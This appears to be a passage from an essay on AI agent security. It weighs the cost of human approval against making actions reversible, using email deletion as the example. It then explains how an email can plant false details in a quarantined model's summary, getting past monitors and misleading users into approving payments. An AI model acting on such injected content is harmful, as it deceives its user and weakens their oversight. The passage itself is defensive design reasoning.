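If a wrongly deleted email wastes an hour of its owner's time and approving a deletion takes five seconds, requiring approval saves time overall when the model gets more than one deletion in 720 wrong. If deleted emails stay recoverable for a month, the time lost to a wrong deletion falls to perhaps a minute, and the threshold rises to one in twelve. Making an action reversible can therefore be better than asking for approval.

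The calculation works for ordinary mistakes, whose rate an operator can measure. It is less useful against attackers, who look for inputs that make p high. When H is a drained bank account or a leaked medical record, an operator would do better to enforce the rule without waiting for a reliable estimate of p.

Monitors and fixed plans can do little to stop the assistant from giving its user false information. If an email causes the quarantined model to report the wrong time for a lunch, the assistant can repeat the error without calling any tool that needs permission. The user may then approve a calendar entry, or a payment, based on a summary that a stranger influenced. An approval screen can reduce this risk by showing the recipient and amount directly from the payment request, so the user doesn't have to rely on the model's description.
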